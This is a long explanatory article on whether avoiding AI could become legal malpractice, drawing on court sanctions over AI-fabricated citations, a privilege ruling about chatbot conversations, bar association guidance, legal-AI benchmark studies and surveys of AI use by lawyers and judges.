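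In early November, Schwartz had sent Cohen a draft of the motion. Cohen showed it to Perry, who was not yet representing him in the case, and she suggested citing a few decisions that had granted early release from supervision. Cohen passed the suggestion on to Schwartz. On 25 November, he sent Schwartz three emails containing cases and summaries he had obtained from Bard, a chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini.

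Cohen, a disbarred lawyer, had no access to Westlaw. He said he had thought Bard was a "super-charged search engine" and had trusted Schwartz to check what it gave him. Schwartz did not check the cases because he thought they came from Perry, whom he considered a renowned trial lawyer.

Schwartz and Cohen disagreed only about whether Cohen had said that Perry would supply some cases, which Schwartz remembered and Cohen denied. Furman thought the disagreement did not matter, because Perry's comments on the draft had given Schwartz an honest reason for his mistake. Furman also believed Schwartz's statement that he would have looked the cases up if he had known that Cohen had found them.

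Whether to sanction Schwartz depended on an unexpectedly technical point. Furman considered three possible sources of authority:

- Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, under which lawyers vouch for the legal basis of what they file. It does not strictly apply in a criminal case, so he used it by analogy.
- A federal statute, known as Section 1927, aimed at lawyers who needlessly multiply proceedings.
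- The court's inherent power to control what happens before it.

The statute and the court's inherent power both require bad faith. Rule 11 does not always require it, but in the Second Circuit it does when the judge, rather than the other side, raises the possibility of sanctions. Furman had raised it himself, so even serious carelessness was not enough for sanctions.

Furman called the citations "embarrassing and certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but he could not find that Schwartz had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had a believable explanation, had apologized, and said he would have withdrawn the citations at once if given the chance. Perry argued that even a quick read should have made Schwartz suspicious. Furman replied that this showed extreme carelessness at most. The fake cases supported an uncontroversial point, and the government's lawyers, who had presumably read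 the motion with some care, had not spotted the problem either.

Furman did not sanction Cohen either. He was surprised that Cohen had mistaken Bard for a search engine, given the press coverage and Google's warnings that Bard might display inaccurate information. But a client is entitled to rely on his lawyer, and it would have been "downright irrational" for Cohen to give his lawyer cases he knew to be fake, since someone would probably find out. The court had also not warned Cohen that he risked a sanction.

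Furman refused to end the supervision early because of testimony Cohen had given in October 2023, in a civil case against Trump. Cohen had testified that he had not evaded taxes and had lied to the earlier judge when he pleaded guilty. Either the guilty plea or the new testimony was false, so Furman thought it "perverse" of Schwartz to offer that testimony as evidence of Cohen's respect for the law. In a footnote, he added that the fake cases from Bard had played no part in his decision.

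That footnote illustrates why a fabricated citation is usually not malpractice. A judge had written that the lawyer's work was negligent, but Cohen would still have had a weak malpractice claim because he could not have shown but-for causation. Plenty of real decisions supported the same point, Perry cited many of them in her reply, and Cohen lost because of his own testimony.

The case also helps explain Furman's remark in January 2026. He had seen firsthand a lawyer embarrassed by relying on a chatbot. He blamed the lawyer for failing to look up three cases, which would have taken a few minutes, rather than for using the chatbot.

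### From a fine to a lost lawsuit

The facts of Schwartz's case helped him, and later lawyers could less easily claim surprise. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), another case about a citation invented by AI, the Second Circuit said that lawyers must at the very least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of", the authorities they rely on. Unlike *Mata* and *Cohen*, *Park* binds every federal trial judge in New York.

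Steven Feldman ignored it while representing Affable Avenue, one of several sellers that the toy company Flycatcher had sued over trademarks and allegedly stolen goods. Judge Failla devotes more than twenty pages of *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* to Feldman's conduct.

In June 2025 Feldman filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found at least 13 cases in it that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. He gave Feldman a day to withdraw the brief and tell the judge. Feldman asked MacMull to check the next draft, but MacMull declined and reported the matter to the court himself.

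Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Feldman to explain. His answer included a passage on scribes in "the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal" and a quotation that he attributed to *Mata* but that actually came from an article about the case. In August, with a hearing on his conduct already scheduled, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. He had meant to cite a real case that he and the other lawyers had previously cited correctly.

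At the hearing, Feldman said he looked for cases on Google and on vLex, a research service with some AI features, and then had AI programs check the brief three times. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis for free at a bar association library, but said he had not had time to go. He admitted that he had never fully checked the citations himself. When Failla remarked that a quarter of his cases did not exist, he corrected the figure to "Fourteen out of 60".

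On 5 February 2026, about three weeks after Furman's panel, Failla threw out Affable's motion and entered a default judgment against it. Affable lost without a ruling on whether it had done anything wrong, leaving only the amount it owed to be decided. Failla acknowledged that this is a harsh sanction. Before imposing it, judges consider whether the misconduct was in bad faith, harmed others, formed a pattern, was corrected and is likely to happen again. All of these factors weighed against Feldman, who had kept filing false citations after repeated warnings. Failla also allowed MacMull to apply for his legal fees.

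Failla nevertheless said that she did "not oppose the use of AI" when lawyers do research or draft their papers. She objected to Feldman's research methods, his refusal to verify the results and his evasions afterward. When he promised new "database reconciliation procedures", she said that most lawyers call this "conducting legal research" and that all of them must know how to do it.

For malpractice purposes, *Flycatcher* differs from *Cohen* because the client clearly suffered a loss. The law treats a lawyer's acts as the client's own, so Affable could not avoid the judgment by blaming Feldman. It might try to recover its loss from him, but it would have to prove that with a competent lawyer it would have won, or at least owed less. Because such a claim would be about a lawyer who used AI badly, it would not help a client whose lawyer had refused to use AI, except perhaps by showing what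 sort of AI use a court considers acceptable.

Feldman's complaint about money deserves more sympathy than the rest of his explanation. He had subscribed to Casetext, a research service with an AI assistant, but dropped it as too expensive after Westlaw's owner bought it. Small firms can't afford some of the tools that large firms use. If courts ever expect lawyers to use AI, they will have to decide whether any AI tool is enough or whether it has to be a good one.

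### New York's state courts raise the penalties

New York's state appellate courts began imposing their own sanctions in 2026. In *LeTennier*, apparently the first such decision, the court ordered the lawyer in January to pay $5,000 for fabricated citations. The New York State Bar Association reports that the court also ordered the lawyer and the client to pay $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal.

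*Landberg v. City of New York* followed in June. The plaintiff had brought an ordinary injury claim after tripping on a loose brick in a sidewalk. The Appellate Division's Second Department, which covers Brooklyn, Queens, Staten Island, Long Island and several counties north of the city, rejected the appeal in a fairly short decision, then wrote a much longer one about the plaintiff's brief.

*Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys’ Faulty Reliance* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the judges found that three of the cases cited in the brief did not exist and that the brief misdescribed some real ones. One invented quotation, supposedly from the state's highest court, was "directly contrary" to that court's position. At oral argument the judges offered the lawyer a 15-minute recess to work out where the cases had come from. He turned it down and said he had found them on Westlaw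 or Lexis, or in a book, a previous case or another brief. He later admitted that AI had invented them.

The court ordered him to pay $8,000 and his firm to pay $2,500, although he had broken the firm's policies. A few weeks earlier, the same court had ordered a father representing himself in a custody dispute to pay only $250 for citing one fake case. The father had admitted his mistake and was not a trained lawyer with access to Westlaw.

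The judges also criticized the opposing lawyers, who had filed their own briefs without mentioning the false citations. In *Cohen*, in 2024, Furman had treated the prosecutors' silence as a sign that the fakes were easy to miss. By 2026 a New York appellate court regarded a similar silence as a failing in itself, because stories about AI's unreliability "have been widespread in the media for years", as quoted by Flanagan. Trial judges in the Second Department's territory have to follow its decisions, so *Landberg* carries more weight in state court than any of the federal trial rulings.

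The plaintiff in *Landberg* had already lost the appeal when the court addressed the brief, and nothing in Flanagan's account suggests that real citations would have changed the outcome.

### Counting the cases

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. His total is not quite a measure of lawyers' carelessness, though people often cite it as one.

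The database covers decisions worldwide in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on false material from generative AI. Most of that material is fake citations, but Charlotin also includes other invented content, such as false quotations. He leaves out cases in which one side merely accused the other, apart from a few he includes at his discretion. He does not try to record every use of AI in court, or every fake citation regardless of its source.

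Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves rather than lawyers. These people owe no professional duty to a client and can't be sued for malpractice. Coverage is also uneven, because American court records are easier to search than those of most other countries.

The figures have been falling in 2026:

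| Period in 2026 | Cases with hallucinated material |
|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
| July to September | 376 |
| 1 October to about 23 November | 117 |

At that rate the last quarter would end at about 200. The true figure will probably be higher, since Charlotin will learn of some cases late. Robert reports that he mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". He is surely right when the cases are compared with the millions of documents that lawyers and litigants file each year. But the database includes only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about, so it cannot show how many went undetected.

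Some errors have also become harder to catch. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a February 2026 opinion by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which said that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law. Anyone can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but a lawyer has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument. Furman's "30 seconds" may be a fair estimate of how long an AI tool needs to produce a draft, but a careful lawyer will spend much longer on it.

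### The risk to client confidences

Furman mentioned confidentiality as well as hallucinations. Four weeks after his remark, another judge on his court showed how serious the confidentiality risk could be. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, faced charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that prosecutors were investigating him, he used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to prepare reports on his possible defenses. FBI agents searching his home found about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers said prosecutors had no right to read them.

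Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed, at a hearing on 10 February 2026 and in a written opinion a week later. As far as he knew, no American court had decided the question before. Heppner relied on attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and on the work product doctrine, which covers material that lawyers, or people working for them, prepare for a lawsuit.

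Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of the requirements for privilege, and probably a third. Claude is not a lawyer, and he considered that alone enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed it to collect what users typed, train its models on it, and disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was a closer question. Heppner said he had wanted to discuss the results with his lawyers, but they had not asked him to use Claude, and Claude tells users that it does not provide legal advice. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterward could not make them privileged.

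The work product argument failed because Heppner had acted on his own, and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he created them. In an earlier ruling, a magistrate judge on the same court had taken a broader view of the doctrine. Rakoff was not bound by that ruling and declined to follow it. His own ruling does not bind other judges.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that the ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. They ask whether a defendant who communicates through an AI translator would also lose the privilege. Rakoff's argument from the privacy policy does not cover every use of a model, because a company can sell the same model under a contract that forbids training on customers' data or sharing it. His first reason, that a chatbot is not a lawyer, would still apply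 to a client who consulted a chatbot alone under such a contract.

A lawyer who uses AI is in a stronger position than Heppner was. Rakoff suggested that if the defense lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, Claude might have counted as something like an expert assistant working for them, and privilege can extend to such assistants. But he also said that Heppner gave up any privilege in information from his lawyers by typing it into Claude. That should worry lawyers who paste a client's secrets into a public chatbot. It is a good reason to refuse a particular AI product, but a weaker reason to refuse every product, including those with proper confidentiality terms.

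### What the bar associations said in 2024

Bar associations began advising lawyers on AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, at first mostly urging caution. In November 2023, California's state bar approved practical guidance that lawyers should check AI output and not delegate their professional judgment to it. In the following year, two other bodies added guidance closer to Furman's prediction that not using AI may become malpractice.

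On 6 April 2024, less than three weeks after Furman decided *Cohen*, the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved a report from its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Much of the report is about risk, but on the duty of competence, the task force wrote that refusing to use technology that makes legal work more accurate and efficient "may be considered a refusal to provide competent legal representation to clients".

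So Furman was not the first to raise the idea in New York. The task force went further than he did in one respect, because it suggested that not using AI could already be a failure of competence, while he said that it might become malpractice. The task force also went well beyond the association's comment on Rule 1.1, which since 2015 had covered only technology that a lawyer already uses.

The statement covers only technology that makes the work more accurate as well as more efficient. Bard did not make Schwartz's motion more accurate, so this wording would not have applied to a lawyer who refused to use it. The task force did not specify who might consider the refusal incompetent. A grievance committee, a judge in a malpractice case and a dissatisfied client could reach different conclusions.

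The report is not law, since the association is a voluntary body that cannot discipline anyone, and its delegates' approval did not change the rules of conduct, which only the courts can amend. A client's expert in a malpractice case could cite the report as evidence of what informed lawyers thought in 2024, but professional custom depends on what ordinary lawyers were doing, and one sentence from a task force is weak evidence of that.

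The task force treated AI tools somewhat like nonlawyer assistants. The lawyer must supervise them, make sure their work is accurate and complete, and protect the client's confidential information. The lawyer remains responsible for the result, much as Castel had said in *Mata*.

The American Bar Association's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI, on 29 July 2024. The committee wrote that as the tools develop and spread, "it is conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use them" to do certain tasks competently. It compared them with email and electronic documents, which were once optional but which lawyers can now hardly manage without.

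In that sentence, a duty to use AI is only "conceivable", would arise "eventually", and would cover certain tasks rather than legal practice as a whole. The limit to certain tasks improves on Furman's version, which referred to a lawyer's "practice" in general. A duty to use AI when searching a million documents could arise many years before a duty to use it when advising a grieving family about a will.

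For the time being, the committee asked only that lawyers become aware of the AI tools relevant to their work, so that they can make an informed decision about whether to use them. It stressed that different lawyers can perform the same task competently in different ways. This is close to New York's rule in *Rosner* that a lawyer may choose among reasonable courses of action. A lawyer who looked into AI and decided against it would have met this request, as with the ABA's 2012 technology comment.

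Opinion 512 does not bind New York lawyers either, because the committee interprets the ABA's Model Rules, not New York's version. Judges and disciplinary bodies often find ABA opinions persuasive, and this one addresses the question Furman later raised. But Furman spoke of "malpractice", while the opinion and the New York report are about the duty of competence. Neither body said that a lawyer who avoids AI would owe a client damages.

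The ABA committee said that relying on AI output without an appropriate degree of independent checking could violate the duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants an AI tool to summarize a large number of long contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries, and found it accurate. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking than a general one, particularly if the lawyer has good experience with it.

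The committee made no such allowance for court filings. It said lawyers must review the AI's output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any errors of law or fact before submitting anything to a judge. It also said a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting information about the client's case into a tool that learns from what users enter, and that a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

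This approach resembles the sampling that lawyers already used to check TAR, and it helps show when they might have a duty to use AI. An AI tool would save little time if lawyers had to repeat all its work by hand, and a client could hardly complain that they had not used it. But if lawyers can safely check only a sample, the tool could save them a lot of time, and refusing to use it would be harder to defend. Any such duty therefore depends largely on how accurate the tools are at each kind of legal work.

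## How well AI does legal work, and how many use it

Furman's prediction depends on whether AI improves legal work and how many lawyers use it, both of which researchers can measure. It is hard to call a lawyer careless for avoiding tools that don't improve the work. And if few lawyers use AI, a client suing for malpractice will struggle to find an expert who can describe using it as ordinary practice. The evidence on quality is good but goes out of date quickly, and the evidence on use is weaker.

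### The first tests

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reported the first randomized controlled trial of AI help with legal analysis. They randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and graded the work without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 made the students much faster, but it improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. On that evidence, a client whose lawyer avoided AI might have had an argument that the work took too long and so cost too much, but not much of an argument that it was done carelessly.

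Legal publishers were by then selling research tools built on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). These tools search a library of real cases and statutes and give the passages they find to a language model, which bases its answer on them. In principle, this should prevent made-up cases like those that embarrassed the lawyers in *Mata*. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 on its own. The paper counted any answer that got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it as a hallucination, a broader definition than most judges use. The figure is therefore not a rate of fabricated citations, although people often quote it as one.

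These results date from the spring of 2024, and both publishers now sell newer products. The study also didn't have lawyers answer the same questions, so it doesn't show whether a junior lawyer with an ordinary database would have been wrong more or less often than the AI tools, which made an error in every fourth or fifth answer.

### Students with better tools

In October and early November 2024, Schwarcz and a larger team tested newer technology. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared students working without AI to students using one of two tools. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a RAG tool from the research company vLex. The team released a working paper in March 2025.

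Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, describes how the study worked. The team recruited 127 students from the law schools of Michigan and Minnesota and gave them six tasks developed with practicing lawyers, including writing an email to a client, drafting a contract, writing a memo and analyzing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, assigned at random. Because every student worked under all three conditions, a few unusually able students could not easily skew the results in favor of one condition.

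The working paper's main figures, as LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports them, were as follows:

| Effect compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality (four of six tasks) | about 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Less time (five of six tasks) | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Higher productivity | about 34% to 140% | about 38% to 115% |
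| Hallucinations in all the students' work | 11 | 3 |

The published article gives a productivity gain of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. The productivity figures are larger than the average gains in quality and speed would produce together. A student who did work 28% better in 28% less time would be about 78% more productive, not 140%. Perhaps a few very fast students pulled the average up. The time savings are a better guide to how many hours AI might have taken off a bill.

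The 127 students did two tasks each, so there were at most 254 pieces of work for each tool. That is roughly one hallucination for every 23 pieces with o1-preview and one for every 85 with Vincent. People also get citations wrong without AI, and Needham reports that students working without it produced about as many hallucinations as those using Vincent.

Both tools made the work clearer, better organized and more professional, but these gains matter little for a malpractice claim because clients rarely lose a lawsuit over a badly organized memo. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the only clear gain came when students used o1-preview to analyze a single document that the researchers had supplied. o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three of the six tasks. This result best supports Furman, because a client can lose a case because of weak analysis.

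Neither tool improved the contract, a nondisclosure agreement. It was the only transactional task, so the trial provides little evidence about lawyers who negotiate deals. The participants were also students, who may have more to gain from help than experienced lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that two law firms and the two universities paid for the work, and that OpenAI and vLex provided free access but no money.

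### Lawyers against software

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared AI with lawyers instead of students. For its first legal report, in February 2025, law firms including Reed Smith and Fisher Phillips helped assemble more than 500 samples of legal work. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) says the lawyers came from Cognia, an outside provider of legal services, and that Vals used its own automated system to compare each response with a reference answer.

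The software did well at answering questions about documents and summarizing them. The lawyers did better at editing contracts and researching in EDGAR, the public database of American company filings. Only one AI product attempted the EDGAR research, and it scored 55.2%, against 70.1% for the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). According to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*, the AI tools beat the lawyers in easy cases but fell short in complex ones that needed more reasoning.

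Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested legal research separately in July 2025. Three specialized products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered 200 questions about American law. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions using any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing where it came from. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

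The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialized products, at around 80%, but cited weaker sources. This is the clearest evidence from 2025 that software could match lawyers at research, but there are several reasons to be cautious about the lawyers' lower score.

The lawyers tended to write short, direct answers, and lost marks for leaving out points in the model answer that a client might not have wanted. They received fewer zeros than the software. Some of the software's zeros may have come from technical failures in which a product returned nothing, which a lawyer would notice immediately. But one completely wrong answer can matter more to a client than a slightly better average. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, and Vals thought they had an advantage where the work called for context and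 judgment.

One set of figures in the report is inconsistent with its total scores. Vals says that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those margins would give AI an overall lead of more than 20 points, but the total scores show a lead of between 5 and 9. The total scores are probably more reliable.

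Companies also chose whether to take part in the test. Vals lets them withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for research testing in the first study left when Vals moved that testing to a separate report. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent. Companies that expect a poor score have a reason to stay out, so the results probably make the industry look better than it is. Many lawyers were using research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that the test did not cover.

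### When AI makes good work worse

Furman was talking about lawyers who "incorporate AI" into their practice, so the relevant comparison is between a lawyer with AI and a similar lawyer without it. A contest between a lawyer and a program doesn't quite address his point. Schwarcz makes the same argument in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, where he says people had been using the wrong benchmark.

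He and three Minnesota colleagues published another trial in April 2026, this time with about 100 students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on an early draft, describes the four stages:

1. The students had up to 75 minutes to combine five legal sources into a memo explaining a rule. The subject was an obscure one, restrictions that stay attached to an object when its owner sells it. One group used Gemini and the other did not.
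2. Both groups took a ten-minute multiple-choice test without AI or the sources.
3. Both groups spent up to an hour applying the rule to a client's problem, again without AI.
4. Both groups had 20 minutes to revise that second memo with Gemini.

The students who used Gemini in the first stage finished sooner, and Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports a 50% to 70% improvement in their work. They also did better in the third stage, when nobody had AI. Using AI early seems to have given them a better starting point, though the researchers had expected it to leave them with a poorer understanding of the law.

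In the last stage, by contrast, students often improved weak drafts with Gemini but sometimes made strong ones worse. A good lawyer could cite this result to defend not having a chatbot polish a finished brief, but not to defend refusing to use AI at the start of research on an unfamiliar subject, where the students gained most. The 20-minute limit may explain some of the damage, since a lawyer with more time could reject bad suggestions.

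In June 2026, Stanford researchers published a study comparing AI models with law professors. According to LeoDex's *Stanford Study*, 16 professors and several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 40 questions about contract law. The AI answers won about 75% of nearly 3,000 blind comparisons. Evaluators flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially harmful, against 12% of the professors'. But answering self-contained questions about contract law is a small part of a practicing lawyer's job. Much of the rest is finding out what happened and deciding which questions to ask.

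### What the models of late 2026 can do

Google and OpenAI have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-preview, so all these trials probably understate what current AI can do. Tests of newer models are more demanding, but they generally lack a human comparison and rely on other AI models for grading.

Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), updated in August, tests AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own. The agents search case law and the web, then write an answer. Practicing lawyers wrote the questions and a checklist for each one, usually with about nine or ten items that a correct answer must contain. An AI model checks the answers against these lists.

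The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, satisfied every item on 55.3% of the questions. With partial credit, it scored 90.6%. A typical failed answer was therefore mostly right but lacked one or two necessary points. Vals thinks such answers may be more dangerous than plainly wrong ones, because they read well and a lawyer may not notice the gap.

The best model in health law answered 80% of the questions completely, while the best in family law answered 41%. Every model did worse when it had to reconcile conflicting authorities, such as courts that disagree or laws that overlap. Litigators spend much of their time on such problems, since a case with only one clear authority often settles.

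Claude Opus 5 took about 31 minutes per question, far longer than Furman's "30 seconds", and each question cost $6.76. That would still be cheap compared with paying a lawyer to answer the question, even if a lawyer spent an hour checking the answer.

For drafting and document review, the most detailed test is the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. Each task consists of an instruction, a set of client documents and a piece of work for the agent to produce (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB, an Open-Source Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) describes one task, about the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The agent has to read eight major contracts and other records, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks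 and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. Its work is graded against a 57-item checklist, and it fails the task if it misses any item.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports results from 19 November on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first. It met 96.3% of the individual criteria but met all the criteria for a task on only 27.1% of the tasks.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. An agent with a 96.3% chance of meeting each of 57 independent criteria would miss about two on average and would meet all 57 only about 12% of the time (0.963⁵⁷). Gemini's actual score of 27% is higher, presumably because many tasks have shorter checklists and its misses tend to occur together. Most of the 73% of drafts that failed were probably close to complete, but a lawyer would still have to find what was missing, with nothing in the draft to indicate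 where.

A company called Artificial Analysis runs the same benchmark with an extra check. Three AI graders compare each piece of work with the client documents, and a task scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* includes these results for models released between September and November 2026:

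| Model | Tasks fully completed | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Spark met more of the criteria than any other model in the table, but it made by far the most material errors, averaging about five for every three tasks. Astra for Law, a version of OpenAI's main model adapted for legal work, made about one material error for every 33 tasks. A lawyer who compared the two only on the criteria would wrongly choose Muse Spark. By late 2026, a single error rate for "AI" in legal work made little sense, because one current product's rate could be more than 50 times another's.

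That large difference is evidence both for and against Furman's prediction. Refusing all AI is harder to justify when at least one product rarely misstates the documents. But a lawyer would have to know which product that was, and the ranking changes every few months.

The published results for these two tests include no scores from lawyers, so the low completion scores are hard to interpret. A good associate (a junior lawyer at a firm) would presumably miss some of the 57 items too. If associates typically completed 60% of the tasks, a lawyer could reasonably leave the work to them, but if they completed 15%, refusing to use AI would look much worse. The AI graders are a smaller concern, since lawyers wrote the research checklists and Artificial Analysis found little sign that its three graders favored their own companies' models.

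### How many lawyers use it

Surveys of lawyers have produced very different figures for AI use, even for the same year. The American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey found that 30% of respondents used AI in their practices, up from 11% in 2023. Clio, which sells software to law firms, reported in its 2024 *Legal Trends Report* that 79% of legal professionals used AI, up from 19%.

Both surveys could be accurate, because they sampled different people and counted different things. "Legal professionals" can include paralegals and office managers, and Clio's 79% covers anyone using AI to any extent. Only about a quarter of Clio's respondents described wide or universal use in their firms. That smaller share is more informative about malpractice, because a lawyer who has used a chatbot once to shorten an email counts toward the 79% but hasn't changed how they practice law. Clio has a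 commercial interest in telling lawyers that their competitors are using AI.

In the bar association's survey, about 46% of respondents at firms with at least 100 lawyers used AI, compared with 18% of those practicing alone. Use has almost certainly grown since 2024, but large firms can still pay for specialized products and for people to test them, so their ordinary practice may be a poor guide to what a solo practitioner should have done.

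### How many judges use it

The evidence on judges is more recent and more carefully collected. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) found that over 60% of federal judges had used an AI tool in their judicial work, as Bloomberg Government reported in March 2026 in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*. Northwestern University researchers and Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, worked on the study with a New York City Bar Association task force.

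In December 2025, researchers emailed a short survey to 502 judges chosen at random from 1,738, and only 112 replied. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work. The share among all judges could differ, because chance alone could move the figure by about nine points either way, and judges with strong views about AI, for or against, may have been more likely to reply.

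Regular use was much less common. Only 22.4% of the judges used an AI tool daily or weekly, and another 19.6% used one monthly. Asked later what they used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38.4% had said they never used any of the listed tools. Fifteen judges gave contradictory answers. Most of them used AI rarely or monthly and may not have thought it worth mentioning, but three had reported using it every week.

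Judges mostly used AI for legal research (30%) and for reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 1.8% used it to draft documents they file in cases, such as orders and opinions. Judges preferred tools made for lawyers to general chatbots, and Westlaw's AI research tool was the most popular. None used Harvey, whose benchmark supplies much of the evidence about current models.

The survey closed less than four weeks before Furman complained about judges with their heads in the sand, and its results partly support him. About 38% of respondents had never used AI in their work, and among district judges, Furman's own rank, the figure was 46.5%. About 24% had no official policy on whether their staff could use it. A law clerk might well be using it without telling them, and one judge answered a question about staff use with "I don't know."

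But the survey also suggests explanations other than stubbornness. Only 39% of the judges recalled their court administration offering any training on AI, and nearly three-quarters of those had attended it. Twenty percent of the judges formally prohibited their staff from using AI. Furman may think that policy is wrong, but a judge who adopts it has at least considered the matter. Some also had evidence that AI can be unreliable. After finishing a memo, one respondent's law clerk asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

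### AI errors in judges' own orders

Two federal judges issued orders containing AI errors in the summer of 2025, which gave their colleagues another reason to be wary by that December. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix after lawyers pointed out false quotations and misdescribed cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi replaced an order that named people who were not parties to the case. The order had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools.

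Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, released in October. In Neals's chambers, a law school intern used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. In Wingate's, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. In both cases the court issued the document before the usual review. Neals's ban on AI did not stop the intern, so a ban does not replace checking the work.

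The letters became public about six weeks before the survey, so some judges may have been reluctant to admit using AI, even in confidence. If so, the true figures are higher. These incidents also make it harder for courts to say that any competent professional would catch an AI error, because judges who regularly criticize lawyers for failing to check citations had signed orders that nobody had properly checked.

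### From averages to one lawyer's decision

Usage surveys can show that AI is no longer unusual among lawyers, but they are weak evidence of professional custom, because lawyers' practices vary by field and task. A client suing over a missed precedent would want to know how many lawyers handling that kind of case use AI to look for precedents, and how many would feel uncomfortable filing a brief without doing so. A survey that asks whether a lawyer has "used AI" doesn't measure either. It counts a litigator who runs every brief through an AI research tool the same as one who has tried ChatGPT only for something unrelated to legal work.

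Schwarcz expects early adopters to set a baseline that other lawyers will have to meet. This is plausible, especially for work that clients can easily compare, such as two firms' reviews of the same contracts. But it may not happen quickly, since courts were still declining to require technology-assisted review years after studies had favored it. Generative AI has spread much faster, but so have reports of its failures, and a careful lawyer could cite either when deciding whether to use it.

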